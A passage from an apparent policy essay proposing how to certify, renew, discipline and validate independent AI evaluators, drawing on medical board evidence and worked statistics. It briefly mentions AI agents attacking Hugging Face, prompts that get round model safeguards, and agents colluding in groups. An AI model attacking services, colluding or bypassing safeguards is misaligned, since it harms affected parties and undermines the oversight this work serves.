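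Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so the laboratories would keep working with them. Bauer-Kahan had heard similar things from other evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She asked what they might be leaving out of their reports to protect their access and contracts.

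SB 813 lets verification organisations accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but evaluators know that a company can still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the danger to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Suppose that four evaluators examine the same model and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. If the company can publish only the most favourable report, the chance that it can present the model as clean is:

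1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

If all four evaluators publish their reports, the fault stays hidden only if they all miss it, a chance of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. These numbers are illustrative, and the 0.8% assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Still, hiring several evaluators can make the public much safer or much worse informed, depending on who controls publication.

In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged leading AI companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested giving several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Signing a letter takes little effort, and some signatories would gain work from these changes, but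 the demand for editorial control addresses the right problem.

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. The November report suggests that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. The two ideas work best together, because a common pool reduces the financial pressure on an evaluator, but she still has to please the company if it can choose her. The trial of environmental auditors described earlier supports this combination, since the auditors were both paid centrally and assigned to firms at random.

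Compulsory assessments have drawbacks too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations may do only the minimum the law requires. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade companies to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done only for show. They could both be right, because a precise requirement makes a test harder to skip but also lets a company see exactly how little it must do to comply.

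A personal credential can help a little with these pressures. The certifying body could require holders to disclose who paid for their work, what access they had and who could edit the report. It could also restore the rule that California dropped, and bar holders from joining a company for a period after they assess it. A ban of, say, six months might be a reasonable compromise. A longer one would discourage good people from working as independent evaluators, because the laboratories are among the best employers in the field.

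The certifying body could face pressure from the employers that pay its exam fees. Suppose 100 of its 400 candidates a year came from one laboratory. That laboratory would supply a quarter of the income from exam fees, and could threaten to stop sending people if too many failed. The body should charge the same fee whether a candidate passes or fails, publish how much of its income comes from each large employer, and keep enough money in reserve to survive losing one. It should also keep its finance staff out of decisions about the cut score.

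### Recognition in other countries

A practitioner in Manchester can test a model that runs in Virginia for a client in Singapore, so a credential that only British employers accepted would be of limited use. ISO/IEC 17024 solves part of this problem, because accreditation bodies in many countries review one another and accept each other's accreditations under international agreements. An American employer could trust that a British certifier accredited by UKAS had a fair procedure and a working system of appeals.

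The employer still wouldn't know whether the British exam was as hard as an American one, because two accredited bodies can test different skills. The bodies could find out by giving holders of each credential the same unpublished set of models with planted faults. If both groups found similar numbers of faults and raised similar numbers of false alarms, each body could accept the other's holders without a new exam. If only the British group did badly on, say, multi-agent systems, British holders could take that part of the American exam.

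Laws vary more from place to place than statistical methods do, so the general credential should test skills that are useful everywhere, with a short separate exam on local rules for anyone who needs it. Someone who moved to California, for instance, would have to learn what a covered audit report must contain, but wouldn't have to prove again that she could isolate a test environment.

A single international board would be simpler than a network of national ones, but if it withdrew from a country, practitioners there could be left without a certifying body. The Behavior Analyst Certification Board (BACB) stopped accepting new applicants from most of the world at the start of 2023, and behaviour analysts in those countries had to find or create alternatives. National bodies that shared exam cases would cost more to run, but practitioners wouldn't depend on one foreign board.

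Governments are interested in independent evaluation, but they haven't agreed on who is competent to do it. Nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks a coalition of mid-sized countries and California could use its economic weight to influence the largest AI companies. O'Shaughnessy expects it to be very hard to create an international framework before the United States has a national one.

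If the certifying boards in two countries trust each other's exams, they can agree privately to recognise each other's credentials, as long as the credential remains voluntary. But they can't overrule a government that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive models. A British biosecurity specialist might hold every relevant credential and still need an American colleague with security clearance to test such a model.

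## Renewing, withdrawing and checking the credentials

A certificate shows what its holder could do on the day she passed, but employers will rely on it for years afterwards. Computing certificates commonly require renewal every three years, and CertNexus uses this interval for its AI practitioner certificate.

AI models change much faster than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single index of how capable each model is. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the lead would change about 22 times in each three-year renewal period (17 /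 28 months × 36 months ≈ 22).

This count exaggerates how much she would have to relearn. In Epoch's table, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.4 and GPT-5.2 Pro, released three weeks later, scores 154.7, and the uncertainty range for each is more than nine points wide. Anyone who could test one could probably test the other the same week. But small changes accumulate between renewals. Someone who qualified in July 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, would have been due for her first renewal in the month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

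### Knowledge that lasts and knowledge that expires

Some of what a practitioner knows about experimental design, statistics and ethics will still be true in 20 years. For example, finding no fault in 300 answers will never prove that a model has none, and practitioners will still have a duty to report a failed test.

Knowledge of current models, tools and types of failure goes out of date. A prompt that gets round one model's safeguards may not work on the next, and a list of common faults written before agents could work in groups would leave out collusion. When diagnosing faults, practitioners can keep using the same method to test rival explanations, but they need to update their list of likely ones.

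People also forget things that are still true. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Rottman, Caddick and colleagues, 2023), a review that the medical boards commissioned, reports that people underestimate how much they will forget, and that the weakest performers are the worst at judging their own knowledge. The certifying body therefore can't leave practitioners to decide for themselves what to revise.

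### What medicine learned from replacing its ten-year exam

American doctors could once earn a certificate for life. The medical boards then began to require an exam every six to ten years. The internal medicine board, ABIM, applied its ten-year rule only to doctors certified from 1990 onwards, which created a natural experiment.

*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared the patients of 956 doctors certified in 1991, who had to renew in 2001, with those of 974 doctors certified in 1989, who never had to. Hospital stays that better outpatient care might have prevented rose by almost the same amount in both groups, with a difference of 0.1 per 1,000 patients a year (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9). However, costs grew more slowly for patients whose doctors had to renew, by $167 per patient a year, or 2.5% of the average cost.

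Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, made a similar comparison at four veterans' hospitals. They found no significant difference on ten measures of care among 68,213 patients, as MDedge reported. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies of renewal, of which 16 found better outcomes, 14 no association and three worse outcomes. This evidence gives little reason to copy the ten-year exam, though most of it is too weak to show that renewal is useless.

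The American Board of Anesthesiology replaced its ten-year exam in 2016 with short questions that doctors answer online through the year. All 24 boards now offer something similar. In two years of data on more than 25,000 anaesthetists, over 94% answered every required question (American Board of Anesthesiology, 2026). When the board repeated questions after wrong answers, typically about ten months later, the share of correct answers rose from 68% to 76%. The board described no comparison group, so some of this improvement may have come from what the anaesthetists learned at work.

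A randomised trial, *The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2025), gives better evidence. It assigned 26,258 family doctors and trainees either to see some of their questions again or not to. Those who saw repeats went on to answer 58% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the others. When the researchers rewrote the questions, the advantage shrank from 15 percentage points to six (58% against 52%). Part of the gain was probably memory of the particular question, but six points is still a useful improvement for so little effort.

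Whether patients benefit is less clear. In *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, Gray, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed endocrinologists who answer ABIM's 30 questions a quarter. Of the 1,015 who replied, 95% said they had learned something, and over half of those still seeing patients said they had changed their care or planned to. The researchers, most of whom work for ABIM, acknowledge that they can't verify what respondents said.

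ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) reports that 28.6% of the top-scoring doctors' patients received tests or treatments of little value, compared with 31% for the lowest-scoring doctors. The difference suggests that the questions measure something real, but it doesn't show that answering them improved anyone's practice, which the lead author describes as a matter for further study. Nobody appears to have compared patients' outcomes under the old exam and the new questions.

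### Hours, questions or cases

The easiest way to renew a credential is to log hours of learning, but a practitioner could meet that requirement by sitting through 20 hours of talks about a model she already knows well. Gray, Qian and colleagues say the evidence on such requirements for doctors is mixed, although they cite a study in which American states' requirements were associated with higher exam scores. *Innovative Mobile App (CPD By the Minute) for Continuing Professional Development* notes that traditional activities have had a limited effect on doctors' performance. The certifying body could recommend courses, but it shouldn't count hours towards renewal.

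Short, frequent questions take little time. Anaesthetists answer up to 120 a year and spend less than 30 seconds on each, which is under an hour in total. The American Board of Anesthesiology also bases up to three questions each season on newly published articles, according to its *MOCA Minute* page. An AI scheme could base questions on incident reports in the same way, so that practitioners answer a question in September about how to prevent something that went wrong in July.

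A practitioner answering at home could paste every question into a chatbot. ABIM lets its doctors use AI tools, and Gray, Qian and colleagues warn that some might do well without learning the material. The danger is greater in an occupation whose members use these tools all day. The questions therefore shouldn't decide who keeps the credential, but they are a good way to teach practitioners and alert them to new kinds of failure.

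Fresh practical cases are the closest of the three to real work, and the most expensive. Anaesthetists also use a version of these, simulated emergencies with a mannequin. Of 634 who took part, 94% said they had made at least one planned improvement to their practice within three months, according to *New simulation program leads to anesthesiologist practice improvements, study finds* in Becker's ASC Review, though this is also self-reported. The better argument for practical cases in AI is that they use new models, so nobody can pass with old knowledge alone.

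The rules below are a proposal for holders of the advanced credential, with illustrative numbers.

| Kind of knowledge | Renewal rule | If the holder falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting: experimental design, statistics, ethics | A 40-question exam every five years, in person and without AI | She has six months to resit |
| Expiring: current models, tools, known types of failure | Ten questions a quarter, with feedback, and two practical cases a year | She takes the full practical exam again |

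Some of the quarterly questions should repeat ones the holder got wrong, including questions on statistics, so that she doesn't forget the material between exams. Holders of the entry credential would answer the quarterly questions and take the five-year exam, but would not have to do the cases, because they have supervisors.

Holders could take one case at each of the twice-yearly exam sittings, so the examiners wouldn't have to train extra models. One missed fault would be weak evidence of incompetence, so the body should look at four cases over two years and require two correct diagnoses. At the detection rates assumed for the practical exam (80% for a competent person and 40% for a weak one), about 97% of competent holders would pass, compared with 52% of weak ones. A weak holder would have about a 28% chance of passing two such periods in a row.

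The public register should show when each holder last passed a practical case. An employer could then see that someone was current in, for example, March 2027, and not only that she once qualified. If a holder took a year off to look after a baby, her entry would just show an older date until she passed a new case.

### A failed test goes missing

The scheme needs a disciplinary procedure because renewal may catch people whose skills have faded but won't catch a skilled practitioner who hides a result. The procedure below is a proposal, and the case is imaginary.

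A hospital wants to launch a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A certified evaluator runs 12 tests. In one of them, the chatbot gives dangerous advice in nine out of 200 long conversations. In her report, she describes only the other 11 tests and says she found no serious problems. The hospital launches the chatbot, and two months later one of its pharmacists comes across the raw results.

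The pharmacist complains to the certifying body. Anyone should be able to complain, and the body should keep a complainant's name from her employer where it can. A member of staff first checks whether the alleged actions would break the code of conduct, because a laboratory could use complaints to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding. If a company only thinks a finding is wrong, someone should rerun the test. The code requires practitioners to record every test, so the pharmacist's complaint goes ahead. If the evaluator is about to sign another launch report, the body can suspend her right to sign for up to 60 days while it investigates.

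An investigator with no ties to the evaluator or the hospital then collects the test plan, the raw results, every draft of the report and the messages about it. The evaluator sees all of this and can reply. The investigator also checks a random sample of the evaluator's earlier reports. If she had left a failed test out of one report in ten, a sample of 20 would include at least one of those reports about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

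A panel of three people who took no part in the investigation holds the hearing. At least one should come from outside the occupation, and none should work for the evaluator's employer or a competitor. The evaluator can bring an adviser and question witnesses. The panel decides what probably happened, then which of the three descriptions in the table fits it.

| Finding | What happened | Evidence for it | Sanction |
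|---|---|---|---|
| Error | She checked the report against her plan, but the software then dropped a test from the final file | A dated record of the check and a complete earlier version | None, but she must send the hospital a correction |
| Negligence | She never compared the report with the plan, as a competent evaluator would | No record of a check, and no sign that she opened the failed test's results | She can't sign reports alone until she has completed three under supervision |
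| Dishonesty | She saw the failure and removed it so that the launch could go ahead | A draft that includes the test, and a message about the launch date | The body withdraws her credential, and she can't reapply for five years |

The panel should base its finding on how much care the evaluator took and what she knew, not on the harm done, because an honest error can injure a patient and a dishonest omission can turn out to be harmless.

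Real cases will often be less clear. She might say she left the test out because she thought the scoring program was counting refusals as dangerous advice. She should still have reported the test and explained her doubts, so leaving it out would be negligent even if she was sincere. If no message or note from the time mentions those doubts, the panel may suspect she invented them later. Blaming an AI agent that drafted the report wouldn't excuse her. But if her manager removed the test from the report after she signed it, she has done nothing wrong unless she found out and kept quiet.

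A sanctioned practitioner has 30 days to appeal to a new panel, on the grounds that the procedure was unfair, new evidence has appeared or the sanction is too harsh. A withdrawal should stay in force during the appeal because someone may rely on the practitioner's next report.

Finally, the body records the result on its public register, with a short explanation that omits the hospital's confidential information. It wouldn't publish errors, since practitioners who feared publicity would be slower to admit them. A finding of negligence could stay on the register for two years, and one of dishonesty for as long as the ban lasts. The register must distinguish "withdrawn" from "expired" so that nobody assumes a retired practitioner lied. If the sample of earlier reports contained more omissions, the body should warn other clients. It can't stop the evaluator from working without a credential,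 so the public record is the main protection it can offer.

### Testing whether the scheme works

A scheme could renew and discipline its members conscientiously and still certify the wrong people. Evidence from medicine and other occupations can't show whether this one does, so somebody has to compare certified practitioners with uncertified ones. The certifying body should pay for the study but let outsiders run it and publish the result, whatever it is.

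The researchers would collect models with known faults and some clean ones, and assign them at random to certified and uncertified practitioners with similar experience, tools and time. They would remove names and credentials from the reports before scoring. Afterwards they could ask the scorers to guess who was certified. If the scorers were right much more than half the time, removing the names and credentials had not hidden who was certified. The faults should have arisen naturally where possible, because certified practitioners will have practised on planted faults for the exam.

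The size of the study depends on the difference it has to detect. Suppose that certified practitioners find 70% of the faults and uncertified ones 60%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one if none exists. If a and b are the two detection rates and m is their average, the number of audits needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

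The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With a = 0.70, b = 0.60 and m = 0.65:

n = (1.322 + 0.564)² / 0.01 ≈ 356

The study therefore needs about 356 audits of faulty models in each group, or 712 altogether, if each audit is done by a different person. It needs more if each practitioner does eight audits, because a skilled person tends to do well on all of them, so eight audits by one person provide less information than eight by different people. With an illustrative correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the number of audits increases by a factor of 1 + (7 × 0.1) = 1.7. Each group then needs about 605 audits and 76 people, compared with 45 people if the results were uncorrelated.

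They also have to count false alarms. By the same formula, distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 20% would require 199 audits of clean models in each group. The whole study would then need 1,110 audits, even without correcting for repeated audits by the same person. At three hours each and $150 an hour, that would cost about $500,000.

Such a study would show whether the credential identifies better practitioners, which is what employers need to know, but not whether the scheme made them better, because good practitioners may be the ones who apply. To find that out, the body could allocate supervised practice places by lottery when it has too many applicants, then test both the winners and the losers a year later.

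### Smaller checks, and reasons to stop

A new scheme probably couldn't afford the full study in its first two years, but it would need far fewer audits to detect a large difference. If certified people found 80% of faults and uncertified people 40%, as in the exam's illustrative figures, 23 audits in each group would be enough. Distinguishing 70% from 50% would take 93 in each group. A small study that found no difference would therefore rule out only a large benefit.

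With a client's permission, the body could also slip a model with a known fault into a certified practitioner's ordinary work. Fifty such audits would be enough to estimate the detection rate to within about 13 percentage points, under more realistic conditions than an exam provides. Alternatively, a second practitioner could repeat one in 20 real audits without seeing the original report. This would show how often one practitioner finds something the other missed, but it would not reveal faults that both missed.

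The body should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it sees any results, because afterwards staff members' interest in keeping their jobs could influence the decision. The rules below are illustrative. With 356 faulty models in each group, the estimated difference in detection rates would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

| Result | What the body should do |
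|---|---|
| Certified people find clearly more faults and raise no more false alarms | Keep the scheme and repeat the study in three years |
| They find more faults but also raise more false alarms | Add clean models to the exam and penalise false alarms more heavily |
| They do better on planted faults but not on natural ones | Replace most of the planted faults in the exam |
| People who came through supervised practice do no better than those who came in on a track record | Shorten the supervised practice |
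| The uncertainty range includes both zero and ten points | Extend the study |
| The uncertainty range rules out an advantage of ten points | Stop issuing credentials until a redesigned exam passes a new study |

Suppose certified practitioners found 62% of the faults and uncertified ones 60%. The true difference could be anywhere from about −5 to +9 points, so the last rule would apply. With a benefit that small, it would be hard to justify supervision that might cost a candidate $11,250. If a second study had the same result, the body should close the scheme and tell employers why, so they stop asking for existing certificates.
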